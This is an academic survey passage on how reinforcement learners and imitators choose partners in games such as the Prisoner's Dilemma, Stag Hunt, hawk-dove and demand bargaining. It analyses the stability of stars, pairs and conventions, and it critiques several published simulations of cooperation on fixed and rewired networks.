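Two defectors who play the Prisoner's Dilemma each get a payoff of 2. If the payoff for isolation is 1, defectors form pairs and stars. If it is 2.5, they do better by avoiding each other, and the circle without returned ties becomes stable. Two cooperators would each get 3, which is more than 2.5, but their cooperation declines as long as they meet, until meeting is worth no more than being alone.

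In the coordination game, which groups can last depends on the payoff from isolation. If it is below 2, both groups of stag hunters and groups of hare hunters can last. Between 2 and 6, stag hunters still gain from meeting, but hare hunters do better alone. Above 6, nobody gains from meeting. The middle range resembles Watts and Jackson's result for costly links, where only the all-stag outcome persisted once a link between hare hunters cost more than it yielded. But their model included occasional mistakes by players, which could start a group of stag hunters. In the learning model without exploration, hare hunters who have learned to avoid each other can stay apart indefinitely, even though each would get 6 if they met and hunted stag.

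### Stars as building blocks

For larger groups, Kianercy and Galstyan relied on simulations and a stability proof for a single star. The simulated groups broke up into separate stars, with a pair as the smallest kind. Forgetting produces the same shapes in Making Friends, but here they arise because a player is rewarded for choosing another only when that player chooses them back.

In a star of $n$ defectors, each outer player has $n-2$ ways to shift her attention from the centre to somebody else. Each of these shifts lowers her reward, and the corresponding eigenvalue is negative. The centre can shift her attention among the $n-1$ outer players in $n-2$ independent ways, none of which changes her reward. The star therefore has $n-2$ zero eigenvalues for its ties (the paper says $n-1$). After a small disturbance, the outer players return their attention to the centre, but the centre may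 keep dividing hers in a new way.

The only published counts come from Kianercy and colleagues, who ran 5,000 random starts with 100 players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. All players ended up defecting, in groups of the following sizes:

| Group | Share of all groups |
|---|---|
| Pair | 91.26% |
| Star of three | 8.41% |
| Star of four | 0.32% |
| Star of five | 0.02% |

About 87% of the players were therefore in pairs. Each pair or star has one meeting a round, so a typical group of 100 had about 48 meetings a round. With uniform ties, the group would have had about one meeting every two rounds, because any two given players choose each other once in 9,801 rounds on average. Learning whom to meet raised average earnings from about 0.01 to almost 1 a round, although nobody cooperated. If the members of each pair had cooperated, they would have earned 3 each.

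Kianercy and colleagues report that larger stars form from fewer starting points, but they do not explain why. The tie equation suggests a reason. Suppose Ben chooses Ann 60% of the time and Cleo chooses her 40% of the time. Ann gets a higher reward from choosing Ben, so her tie to him strengthens and her tie to Cleo weakens. This makes Ann a more rewarding choice for Ben and a less rewarding one for Cleo. A star forms only if both Ben and Cleo come to choose Ann almost always before she ends up choosing only one of them. Each additional outer player makes this less likely.

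Pairs are also more robust once they have formed. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under a broad family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation, an equilibrium in almost all games attracts every nearby state only if it is strict, meaning that each player has a single best reply. The coupled equations without exploration fit this framework because they are the ordinary replicator equation for a game in which one player chooses Ann's partner, another chooses her action, and both receive her payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an even number of players, a complete division into pairs of defectors is strict. A star is not strict, because its centre is indifferent between the outer players, and neither is a network with a player whom nobody chooses.

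For individual Q-learners, this difference could matter more than in the equations. Nothing corrects a chance shift in how a centre divides her time, so such shifts could add up until an outer player hardly ever met her. The equations contain no noise, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

### Exploration can stabilise the uniform network

With exploration, the entropy term pulls ties and actions towards equality. In a star, the centre now tends to choose all outer players equally often, whereas without exploration this division was open. The term also makes isolated players act more randomly. At $T = 0.05$, Ann and Ben in the isolated pair almost never cooperate, while Cleo cooperates nearly half the time because she hardly ever meets anyone and her choice of action is almost entirely random.

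In the uniform network, all players must cooperate with the same probability $p$, as Kianercy and Galstyan prove. For the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 2 and an isolation payoff of zero, it solves

$$p-2 = 2T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The factor 2 is there because each player has a meeting only every other round on average, which halves the reward from defecting. The fastest-growing deviation from the uniform network then grows at the rate

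$$\lambda = \tfrac12\Big(v-k-2T+\sqrt{(v+k)^2+12\,g\,m}\Big)$$

where

$$v=\frac{p^2+2}{4},\quad k=\frac{p(1-p)}{4},\quad g=-\frac{p(1-p)(2-p)}{2},\quad m=\frac{p+2}{8}$$

Here $v$ is a quarter of the average payoff from a meeting and measures how strongly a mutual leaning reinforces itself. The effect of one player's cooperation on another's is $k$, the effect of ties on cooperation is $g$, and the effect of cooperation on ties is $m$.

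At $T = 0.3$, players cooperate about 4% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.14, so the uniform network is unstable. At $T = 0.4$ they cooperate about 8% of the time and $\lambda$ is $-0.06$. The change comes at

$$T \approx 0.375,\qquad p \approx 0.071$$

If all players always defected and could change only their ties, the critical exploration rate would be 0.5, a quarter of the payoff of 2. The uniform network therefore becomes stable at a lower exploration rate when players also learn how to act.

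The reason is that players who meet more often also defect more consistently. Suppose that at $T = 0.375$ Ann and Ben each choose the other 60% of the time, while Cleo still divides her choices evenly between them. Ben returns Ann's choice more often than Cleo does, which makes him worth 0.20 more to her. But Ann and Ben now have more to gain from defecting, so their cooperation falls from 7.1% to about 5.5%. Cleo has fewer meetings, so her cooperation rises to about 10%. This difference in cooperation offsets 0.05 of Ben's advantage, and exploration offsets the remaining 0.15. If everyone always defected, exploration would have to offset the full 0.20, which requires $T = 0.5$.

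Kianercy and Galstyan describe the uniform network as globally stable above the critical value, meaning that a group would reach it from any starting point. They support this with a diagram but no proof, and the claim is false just above 0.375 because the same equations also have a stable star-like rest point there. At $T = 0.385$, for example, the star's outer players choose the centre about 77% of the time. The star remains stable up to about $T = 0.39$, so in this narrow range the final network depends on where the group starts.

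### The critical value in the coordination game

For the coordination game, Kianercy and Galstyan give a critical exploration rate of 0.36. This number concerns the players' actions, not the stability of their ties. In a uniform network of three, the probability $p$ of hunting stag solves

$$5p-2 = 2T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Below $T = 0.36$ the equation has three solutions: one with mostly stag, one with mostly hare, and one in between. If the ties stayed uniform, the outer two would be stable and the middle one unstable. Above 0.36 only the mostly-stag solution remains.

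According to their eigenvalues, the uniform network itself becomes stable at a much higher value, about $T = 1.03$ with an isolation payoff of zero. There, players hunt stag about 64% of the time. If they kept this probability fixed and learned only whom to meet, the critical value would be 0.86. Learning what to do therefore raises the critical value here, although it lowers the value in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two stag hunters who meet more often also hunt stag more consistently, which makes each a better partner for the other.

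With two players who meet every round, the factor 2 disappears from the equation, and hare hunting remains possible up to about $T = 0.73$. Kianercy and Galstyan found that in most coordination games only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives high exploration. Stag is risk-dominant in this example because it earns 3 on average against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either, while hare earns 2.5. In Skyrms and Pemantle's Stag Hunt, hare is risk-dominant, and stag hunting disappears at about $T = 0.035$ in a uniform network of three and 0.07 in a pair. Pairing off therefore lets stag hunters tolerate twice as much exploration, even with no hare hunters to avoid.

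A temporary change in exploration can therefore have a lasting effect. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) shows that tuning the exploration rate can move learners from one equilibrium to a better or worse one. If two hare hunters in Kianercy and Galstyan's game raised $T$ above 0.73 for long enough and then lowered it, they would end up hunting stag. In Skyrms and Pemantle's game, raising $T$ above 0.07 would turn two stag hunters into hare hunters, and they would still hunt hare after $T$ fell.

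### Fixed networks with more players

Research on fixed networks gives a different impression of how group size affects the exploration that learners need. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, looked for exploration rates high enough to guarantee that Q-learning reaches a single equilibrium from any start. When all linked players play the same game, a sufficient condition is

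$$T > \tfrac12\,\sigma\,\lVert G\rVert$$

where $\sigma$ depends on the payoffs and $\lVert G\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. With $N$ players, $\lVert G\rVert$ is $N-1$ if everyone is linked to everyone, $\sqrt{N-1}$ in a star, and 2 in a ring of any size. *Convergence and Connectivity* extends this approach to random networks. In its simulations, even 200 players converged at low exploration rates if each had few links.

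In the model with partner choice, by contrast, larger groups need less exploration to keep the uniform network stable. For more than three players with fixed actions, the critical value is $r/(n-1)$. Much of this difference comes from how often players meet. On a fixed network, players meet all their neighbours every round, so more links mean larger total payoffs. Under mutual choice, each player chooses one partner a round, and in a large uniform group that partner rarely chooses her back. If each link in Hussain and colleagues' model had the same low meeting probability, $1/(n-1)^2$, their bound for a fully linked group would also fall as $1/(n-1)$.

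## Simulations of conflict and unequal bargaining

In the hawk–dove game, each player wants her partner to yield. Two players who took turns yielding would do much better than two who chose at random, but they would need some way of telling whose turn it was. In the model of Foley and colleagues, they can tell by who is visiting whom. Each meeting has a visitor and a host, both players know their roles, and each can learn to behave differently in the two roles.

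### Two conventions and two kinds of hub

The players learn by additive reinforcement with open doors. Each has one set of weights for choosing whom to visit, another for choosing hawk or dove as a visitor, and a third for choosing hawk or dove as a host. What a player earns as a host changes only her hosting weights, so only visitors learn whom to meet. Foley and colleagues argue that people can control whom they visit but not who visits them. The groups had 20 to 2,000 players, and the runs lasted a million rounds. The forgetting rate was usually 0.01, and the error rate was 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

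With very rare exceptions, the runs ended close to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Behaviour | Who visits whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership convention | Everyone plays hawk at home and dove away | All hosts about equally popular |
| Host–guest convention | Everyone plays dove at home and hawk away | All hosts about equally popular |
| Dove hub | One player always plays dove, the rest always play hawk | The rest visit the hub |
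| Hybrid | A few hubs play dove at home and hawk away, the rest always play hawk | The hubs visit each other, and the rest visit the hubs |

Biologists call the first convention "bourgeois" and the second "paradoxical". Both are correlated equilibria, in which players act on a signal they can all see and nobody gains by ignoring it. With the payoffs used earlier, where a dove gets 0.2 from a hawk and 0.6 from another dove, either convention gives players an average of 0.6, the same as taking turns. No run ended at the mixed equilibrium, which is unstable when the two roles have separate weights, for the reason given in the last section.

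A dove hub avoids fights without any signal, and she earns the most even though she always yields. In a group of 20 with these payoffs, she gets 0.2 from each of her 19 visitors and 0.2 from her own visit, for a total of 4 a round. The hawks earn little more than 1 each.

### Why hosts learn to yield

The host–guest convention was by far the most common outcome when hosts and visitors had the same payoffs. As a control, Foley and colleagues made players choose their hosts at random while still learning how to act in each role. The two conventions then came up equally often, so the bias must come from learning whom to visit.

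A visitor does better when her host plays dove. She gets 1 instead of 0 if she plays hawk, and 0.6 instead of 0.2 if she plays dove. Suppose half the hosts play dove 60% of the time and the other half 40%, while visitors choose hawk or dove with equal probability. A visitor's payoff averages 0.52 with the first group and 0.38 with the second, so visits shift towards the hosts who play dove more often. Visitors now meet doves more than half the time, which makes hawk more attractive to them. Against a visitor who plays hawk, a host gets 0.2 by playing dove and 0 by playing hawk, so once most visitors play hawk, the popular hosts learn to play dove more consistently.

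Visitors who yield have no comparable advantage. A host would rather receive a dove than a hawk, but she cannot choose who visits, so a visitor who fights loses no hosts unless they fight back.

This feedback often produces a dove hub first. The hub also visits others, and if she finds another host who plays dove, she can get a payoff of 1 by playing hawk there. She then returns to that host and learns to play hawk when visiting while still playing dove at home. The rest of the group soon learns the same convention. Some groups adopted it directly, but most went through a stage with hubs.

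Unequal payoffs can work against the feedback. If a dove gets 0.2 from a hawk when hosting but 0.5 when visiting, a meeting under the ownership convention is worth 1.5 to the two players together, and one under the host–guest convention only 1.2. With random visiting, such a bias made the favoured convention proportionally more common. With learned ties, the host–guest convention remained common under moderate biases, and ownership overtook it only when the payoffs favoured ownership very strongly. (One chart caption in the paper reverses the direction of the bias, if its subscripts mean the same as in the text.) Starting players with random instead of equal action weights made the host–guest convention even more common, presumably because some hosts were already more likely to play dove and visitors could find them at once.

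Foley and colleagues describe the simulations with equal payoffs as a search of the entire payoff space, apart from cases near its edges. This is feasible because they fix two of the four payoffs, at 1 for a hawk who meets a dove and 0 for a hawk who meets a hawk. The breadth of the search is a strength, since nobody can suspect them of choosing a convenient example. But fixing those two payoffs matters more for these learners than in ordinary game theory. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged, yet an additive learner would get at least 10 from anything she did, and early luck would influence her far more than the differences between 10, 10.2, 10.6 and 11. The search also covers only games in which a fight earns nothing, so it cannot show what happens when fights cause injury, which would require negative payoffs that the learning rule does not allow.

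### Territory and ownership

Game theorists have explained territorial behaviour in animals, where intruders yield to owners, as an arbitrary convention that avoids fights. The opposite convention, where owners yield, avoids fights equally well but seems to be much rarer in nature. If partner choice also favours owners yielding, territorial behaviour needs another explanation. Foley and colleagues suggest that holding a territory is valuable in itself. In their model, a host who yields keeps her home, and losing a contest never kills a player or stops her from breeding. The researchers expect different results where territories are scarce.

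Two members of the group, Smead and Forber, examined whether ownership is a convention in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2020). Ownership can be a true convention when the stakes are low, but it rarely evolves under those conditions. It usually does evolve when the stakes are high, but it is then no longer a convention because the value of the resource determines the outcome. They argue that a conventional norm of ownership could still have begun under high stakes.

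### Errors and learning speeds

With forgetting and no errors, nearly all groups reached hybrid outcomes. Hubs can persist because players who forget lock in to a single host, as in Friends I. In simulations of 1,000 players, popularity was more uneven than in a random graph, with a few hosts far more popular than the rest. Foley and colleagues regard this as a possible source of the hubs in real social networks. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because almost any process that produces favourites would make popularity more uneven than in a random graph.

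Errors usually removed the hubs. Occasional random visits let hubs discover each other, the host–guest convention spread, and hubs then no longer offered visitors anything special. Foley and colleagues describe the resulting network as close to random mixing. This is probably true of how many visitors each host receives, but not of how each player distributes visits. When every host yields, every visit is worth 1, and visitors are playing Friends I with forgetting and errors. With 20 players and both rates at 0.01, a standard approximation for that process implies that two visits a player makes at about the same time go to the same host more than a third of the time, compared with 5% if ties were even. Different players have different favourites, so no host stands out.

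In the Stag Hunt, the speed of learning ties relative to strategies determined which equilibrium a group was likely to reach. Foley and colleagues found that it had little effect here. With errors, groups settled on the host–guest convention in most cases, though less often when ties changed slowly. Without errors, fast-changing ties made hubs and hybrids more likely.

The test may be weaker than it looks. One way they slowed the learning of ties was to raise the initial tie weights, which soon fade with forgetting. At a forgetting rate of 0.01, making these weights a hundred times larger delays partner learning by only a few hundred rounds in a run of a million. Some groups could settle on the ownership convention during that delay, which would explain the modest effect. Making ties change slowly throughout a run would require lowering the forgetting rate for ties alone.

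Because players sometimes make errors, a group can in principle leave any convention, so the share of runs near each one after a million rounds may differ from its long-run frequency. Skyrms and Pemantle, for example, observed three players in Friends II who stayed near an unstable star for five million rounds. But the control with random visiting ran under the same conditions and gave an even split, which is good evidence that learning whom to visit caused the bias over this time span.

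### Players of unequal strength

In the models described so far, neither hawk wins when two fight. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) ranks the players by fighting ability and gives the higher-ranked of two hawks a payoff $f$, while the loser still gets nothing. In the paper's main example, a dove gets 0.4 against a hawk and 0.6 against another dove.

Consider first a player who meets others at random and outranks a share $R$ of them. Against hawks, she earns $Rf$ on average by fighting and 0.4 by yielding. Against doves, she always does better as a hawk. She should therefore fight everywhere, at home and away, if

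$$Rf \ge 0.4$$

The top player outranks everyone, so she abandons the convention as soon as $f$ reaches 0.4. At $f = 0.6$ the condition holds for the top seven of the 20 players, and at $f = 0.7$ for the top nine. The lowest-ranked player loses every fight, but she can gain by playing hawk on visits if more than half her hosts yield. In the simulations with random visiting, the convention survived among the lower ranks until $f$ was near 0.7. It then collapsed, and the group split into a top half who always fought and a bottom half who always yielded.

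With learned ties, the convention survived at every value of $f$ up to 1, the largest tested. Players stopped visiting the bullies and went to hosts they outranked. The share who always fought peaked at about 20% at $f = 0.7$ and was only about 15% at $f = 0.9$, because most players then had so many stronger visitors who fought that they had more reason to yield at home. Once $f$ reached 0.4, the surviving convention was always host–guest. Under ownership, every weaker player would have to yield when visiting, but even the second-weakest can win a fight at the home of the weakest.

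At high $f$, weaker players earned more than stronger ones. Each player visits everyone below her about equally often, so the lowest of 20 players can expect around 3.5 visitors a round. She earns about 1.4 from them by yielding and 1 from her own visit. The top player earns only the 1 from her own visit, because nobody visits her.

In a further version, Foley and colleagues recalculated the ranks every 1,000 rounds from total past earnings. When $f$ was at least 0.4, the players went through cycles. A popular host who yields grows rich and rises in rank. She learns that she can win fights at home and starts to fight there. Visitors learn to avoid her, her earnings fall behind, and she drops in rank until yielding is again the better choice. She can learn to yield again only from visits made in error, which at an error rate of 0.01 still bring a host whom nobody wants to visit about one visitor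 every 100 rounds. All players spent similar amounts of time at each rank, so long-run inequality disappeared. Fights were more common than with fixed ranks, because players had to keep finding out who had become aggressive. About 11% of meetings were fights, still well below the 31% under random visiting with fixed ranks.

Foley and colleagues report that the convention survives even if players learn whom to visit 100,000 times more slowly than how to act. In their formula, though, the slowdown only multiplies the payoffs added to tie weights. With a forgetting rate of 0.01, this has the same effect as larger initial weights and would delay partner learning by about a thousand rounds. They also found that slower partner learning greatly lengthened the cycles. This does not follow from the formula, so the program may have slowed forgetting as well.

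The same group found in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) that networks which change along with behaviour can help spite emerge. Spite is behaviour that harms both others and oneself.

### If hosts could refuse

Players avoid visiting a bully, but she can still visit anyone she likes, play hawk, and get 1 from every host who yields. Her visits even help sustain the host–guest convention, because the others learn from them that hosts do worse by fighting than by yielding.

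The bias towards that convention probably depends on one-sided choice. If hosts could also favour some visitors over others, they would prefer those who play dove, from whom they get 0.6 instead of 0.2. This would push visitors to yield, which favours the ownership convention and counters the pressure that visitors now put on hosts. In one version of the 2018 model, Foley and colleagues let both sides learn whom to meet, and a dove hub with hawk visitors usually emerged. But each player in that version seems to have used the same action weights as host and as visitor. If so, neither convention was possible, and comparing the versions cannot show what two-sided choice alone would do.

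Allowing hosts to refuse visitors would change little by itself, because a host who turns a hawk away gets nothing, while one who yields gets a positive payoff. A learner would therefore come to accept everybody. Refusal would matter if hosts had limited time. A hub who could receive only one visitor a day would earn at most 0.2 from a hawk instead of 3.8 from nineteen, and the other eighteen visitors would have reason to try someone else. Both the hub's high income and the rise of popular hosts in the rank cycles depend on unlimited hosting.

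*Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (2009) gives both players some control over whether their tie lasts. The strength of a tie depends on how satisfied each player is, and players are more likely to cut weak ties. Hawks did not disappear, but peaceful outcomes were possible. Strategies in the model spread by imitation, so the result does not isolate the effect of letting both sides choose.

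### Bargaining between labelled groups

Limited time and the right to leave are both central to the model of scientific collaboration in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science* (Rubin and O'Connor 2018). Two researchers divide 10 units of credit. Each demands 4, 5 or 6 and receives that amount if the demands total no more than 10. Otherwise both get nothing. As in hawk–dove, a high demand succeeds only if the other side gives way, but here an equal split is also an equilibrium.

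Every researcher belongs to a visible majority or minority and can make different demands of her own group and of the other. Group membership can therefore determine who yields, as the roles of host and visitor do in the hawk–dove model. Players in that model take turns as host and visitor, but a minority member who yields to the majority does so every time. Rubin and O'Connor call it a discriminatory norm when one group demands 6 from the other, which demands 4 in return.

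Their players use myopic best response instead of reinforcement learning. Occasionally, a player switches to the demand that would have earned her the most against her partners' latest demands. She must know what each partner last demanded, and she remembers nothing earlier.

On a fixed network, being in the minority can itself be a disadvantage. If the minority is half the size of the majority, a minority member has on average twice as many links to the other group as a majority member does. Suppose a minority member has two such links, a majority member has one, and initial demands are random. The majority member's best reply is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6. The minority member's best reply is 4 with probability 5/9, 5 with probability 3/9 and 6 with probability 1/9, because 6 is best only if both partners demand 4. The minority therefore tends to start with low demands, and the majority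 learns to demand more. If the possible demands are instead 1, 5 and 9, the minority's most likely best reply is 5, and the disadvantage disappears. In *Structural Inequality in Collaboration Networks*, Ventura (2022) uses the same learning rule without any labels and finds that a researcher's position in a fixed network is enough to create inequality.

Rubin and O'Connor then held a discriminatory norm fixed and let only the links change. Two simulated researchers must both agree to form a link, either can end it, and each can have only a limited number. A minority member gets 4 from a majority partner and 5 from one of her own group. Once she has no free links, she drops majority partners whenever she can replace them with minority ones. At least 95% of links ended up within groups, provided the minority was large enough for its members to fill their links with each other. Majority members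 would have preferred to keep their minority partners, from whom they got 6.

With open doors, this separation would not occur. The minority could not turn away majority members, who would learn to visit them more often. The learning rule also matters, because best response chooses a payoff of 5 over 4, while additive reinforcement strengthens both choices. If minority members learned only from their own visits and forgot nothing, their accumulated payoff would have to grow about 32-fold each time the ratio of majority to minority visits halved.

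In simulations where 100 researchers, each with at most 3 or 9 links, changed both their demands and their links, the groups separated only partly. Some pairs across the groups settled on equal shares and stayed together, while unequal links tended to break. Rubin and O'Connor measured separation on a scale where 0 means links match the groups' shares of the population and 1 means all links are within groups. In two example runs with a 30% minority, separation was 0.49 where most of the majority came to demand 6 and 0.10 where equal demands spread. Across all runs, separation tended to be greater where there was more discrimination, but the results were widely scattered.

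A majority member who had lost all her minority partners stopped revising her demand of them, so she could remain ready to demand 6 indefinitely. Counting such players overstates how much unequal treatment still occurs, but they would demand 6 again if the groups were brought back together.

Larger rewards for mixed collaboration can prevent separation without making the division fair. If a mixed pair produces 12 units and the minority member gets 40%, her 4.8 is less than the 5 she can get within her group. At 14 units she gets 5.6 and prefers the mixed pair, while her partner gets 8.4. If her share is only 30%, the pair must produce about 17 units for her to stay. A funding agency that subsidises mixed teams could therefore bring the groups together, but minority members would then accept an unequal division they had avoided by working among themselves.

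## Large simulations: fixed networks against rewired ones

Most of the models so far let any player meet any other. In large simulations, researchers more often place the players on a graph, where each plays only with her neighbours. Players with fixed links can learn only how to act, while those who can rewire their links can also leave a bad neighbour and find another. Comparing the two cases should show what partner choice adds to cooperation, but few simulations allow a clean comparison, because models with rewiring often also change the learning rule or the players' information. Nearly all the simulations use the Prisoner's Dilemma.

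### Learners on fixed networks

In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies*, Shijun Wang and colleagues compared Q-learners with players who copy their most successful neighbour. Cooperation among the copiers depended heavily on the shape of the graph. In one example with 225 players, replacing 37 of the 900 links completely changed how many cooperated. The Q-learners cooperated about equally often on small-world graphs, which have mostly local links and a few shortcuts, and on scale-free graphs, where a few players have very many links. They also kept cooperating when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was so high that almost no copiers cooperated.

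Wang and colleagues attributed this to long memory and occasional random choices, and tested the idea by adding both to the copying rule. Players cooperated more when they compared total earnings from all past rounds instead of earnings from the last round. When they also had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing the opposite of what they meant to copy, the shape of the graph mattered less.

The Q-learning result is hard to interpret, though. The researchers chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it had produced high cooperation in early trials. They also started the exploration rate at 10,000 and divided it by $t$ in round $t$. If they divided the previous round's rate, the players almost stopped exploring within ten rounds, and their later behaviour may largely reflect early luck. If they divided the starting rate, it was still 2 at the end of the 5,000 rounds, and a player who valued defection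 one point above cooperation would still have cooperated 38% of the time. Either schedule could make cooperation look insensitive to the graph.

Ezaki and Masuda tested fixed links more directly. They placed 100 Bush–Mosteller learners on a ring, where each played with its nearest neighbours. In one version the players kept their places, and in the other they moved to random places after every round. The ring was the same in both, so any difference had to come from meeting the same neighbours again. Keeping the same places raised cooperation only when the benefit of cooperating was large compared with its cost (six to one, but not two to one) and each player had few neighbours. This agrees with experiments on people, which a later section covers.

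The learning rule may explain this. Neighbours who both cooperate encourage each other to continue, and in the runs where fixed places helped, cooperators tended to be next to other cooperators. But players respond to their average payoff from all neighbours. With a benefit of 6, one neighbour's cooperation adds 3 to the average payoff of a player with two neighbours but only 1 to that of a player with six. In the main example with the lower benefit, even full cooperation gives each player a payoff of $2-1=1$, which equals their aspiration level, so it never makes them more cooperative. Fixed places made little difference at other aspiration levels either.

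Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, also found that having few neighbours helps cooperation. They simulated 32 players, each with her own neural network to estimate Q-values. Players met randomly chosen neighbours and could see an opponent's last action. On random graphs with more than a fifth of all possible links, most groups ended in complete mutual defection. Defection was also more common on scale-free graphs with more links. In the small-world graphs, the average number of neighbours was always four, but defection still became more common as random links replaced local ones.

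Son and colleagues offer two explanations. A player with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, which reduces the long-run reward for cooperating with someone who retaliates. Defection can also spread from neighbour to neighbour more quickly when paths through the graph are short.

The first explanation is incomplete, because opponents see a player's last action no matter whom she played, so a new neighbour can punish her as easily as an old one. The second explanation relies on the small-world graphs, where random links shorten paths but also break up clusters of players who are all linked to each other. The simulations don't separate these two effects.

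In another experiment, the players could choose partners from the whole group, a setup the next section covers. When they saw only one past action, telling them who their opponent was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. Defectors could then learn which individuals to exploit.

Having more neighbours can make reinforcement learners cooperate more, as it did in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023). The players in that model adjust how much they deliberate as well as whether they cooperate, so the effect of extra neighbours seems to depend on what else the players are learning.

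Exploration can also undermine cooperation on a fixed graph. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) put 900 players on a grid and had a single neural network choose for all of them. The more the players explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, when learning had stopped and all groups had the same low exploration rate. Weng and Lee attribute this to the shared network, which learns from everyone's random choices at once.

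To test this, Weng and Lee trained ten separate networks for 90 players each. With separate networks, the harm from exploration no longer increased steadily and partly reversed at high exploration rates. But these players cooperated so little overall that they had to lower their cut-off for cooperation from 55% to 15%. Sharing a network may therefore help cooperation more than it harms it.

Weng and Lee's conclusion about the graph is also doubtful. They state in the abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in their results a random graph with four neighbours per player had almost as much cooperation as the grid. Only the small-world graph had little cooperation at every exploration rate. They attribute this to its long-range links, but the random graph has even more of them. Another possible cause is that players in a small-world graph usually have unequal numbers of neighbours,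 while the neural network's input has room for exactly four.

### Rewiring with imitation

The best-known models of rewiring use imitation. In the 2006 model by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, a player linked to a defector may replace that link with one to a neighbour of the defector. Players also compare payoffs with their neighbours and tend to copy those who earn more. Cooperators take over the population if links change fast enough relative to strategies.

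The model of Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, also from 2006, shows most clearly why speed matters. Links form and break at rates that depend on the strategies of the two players. If a link forms at rate $f$ and breaks at rate $g$, it exists for a share

$$\phi = \frac{f}{f+g}$$

of the time. When links change much faster than strategies, players in effect receive each payoff multiplied by the corresponding $\phi$. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets −1. Suppose that links between cooperators exist 90% of the time and links between a cooperator and a defector 30% of the time. The average payoffs are then:

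| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 0 |

When links adjust before strategies change, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. Cooperation is then the better reply to cooperation, and cooperators earn more than defectors once they make up over 20% of the population. If strategies change before the links have adjusted, the players still face the original Prisoner's Dilemma. In the small groups of Skyrms and Pemantle, the relative speed of these two changes also determined whether players hunted stag or hare.

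A changing network can help cooperation even if the players have no say in how it changes. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin proved in 2023 that switching between networks can favour cooperation among imitators even when each network, if fixed, would inhibit it. Comparing chosen rewiring only with a fixed network therefore cannot show whether a benefit came from the choice or merely from the change. A control with random rewiring is also necessary.

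Rewiring was not what made players cooperate in an early model without imitation. In Ebel and Bornholdt's *Evolutionary games and the emergence of complex networks*, players tried out a random new strategy or a random new neighbour and kept the change if it raised their own payoff. Strategies could depend on the opponent's last move. At every speed of rewiring tested, from a 0.1% chance per step to certainty, the players settled on cooperative equilibria in which most used tit for tat, which means starting with cooperation and then repeating the opponent's last action. Tit for tat is already an equilibrium between two fixed players. Rewiring mainly made the numbers of neighbours far more unequal, with a variance up to 20 times that of the initial random graph.

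### When learners replace imitators

The result of Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak need not hold for players who learn from their own payoffs. An imitator compares herself with established defectors, who have already lost many of their links to cooperators. A reinforcement learner who tries defection still has all her links, so she gets 5 from each cooperating neighbour at first and loses those neighbours later. She will learn to cooperate only if she connects the later loss with the earlier defection.

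In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Fan, Leung and Turrini gave their learners a way to make this connection. They kept the general design of the 2006 model and used the payoffs in the example above, but their 100 players learned by reinforcement both how to act and when to form or cut links. Cutting a link brought no direct reward. At the end of each episode, the players adjusted the value of every choice towards the total reward they had received from that choice onwards, so a good cut could get credit for the better meetings that followed.

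The players first learned to defect, within about 500 episodes. By episode 7,000 they had learned to leave defectors and keep cooperators, and from about episode 10,000 everyone cooperated. When the players could not change links, they met at random and mutual defection took over. In this model the players learned to choose partners well while defection was still common, and this made cooperation profitable afterwards. They could see each other's last action, though, so the result does not show that learners could do the same from payoffs alone. (The next section looks at such information in detail.)

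*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduces the problem to two players, who have separate policies for acting and for cutting their link. When one player was biased towards always cooperating and the link could not be cut, or the players had only half the opportunity to cut it, the other player learned to exploit the cooperator and cooperation collapsed. With full rewiring, the cooperator could defend herself by leaving. When the bias was towards tit for tat instead, cooperation depended less on learning when to cut the link, because retaliation already discouraged defection. Leaving therefore protects a player even without a better partner elsewhere, but it matters most for players who would not otherwise retaliate.

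Players can also refuse games instead of rewiring their links. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) gave each player on a grid four fixed neighbours. Each round, she chose which of them to play, and a game took place only if both agreed. One neural network learned these choices, and another learned whether to cooperate with everyone she played. The players came to prefer cooperative neighbours, similar players formed clusters, and players cooperated more than in a comparable imitation model.

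These players had little direct reason to refuse a defector, because a cooperator gets 0 from meeting one, the same as from not playing. Refusal mainly hurts the defector, who loses the chance to exploit the cooperator. However, the players also compared their own payoffs with the average payoff in the whole population for the action they had not taken. This comparison matters because it gave them some of the information that imitators have, which could account for part of the cooperation.

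Two other models combine reinforcement with rewiring. In *Evolution of cooperation on reinforcement-learning driven-adaptive networks* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2024), players use reinforcement learning to change their links and avoid unfavourable neighbourhoods. They cooperate more than players in existing models on networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbours. But the shape of the network also changes, so it is unclear how much of the extra cooperation comes from leaving bad neighbours and how much from the new shape.

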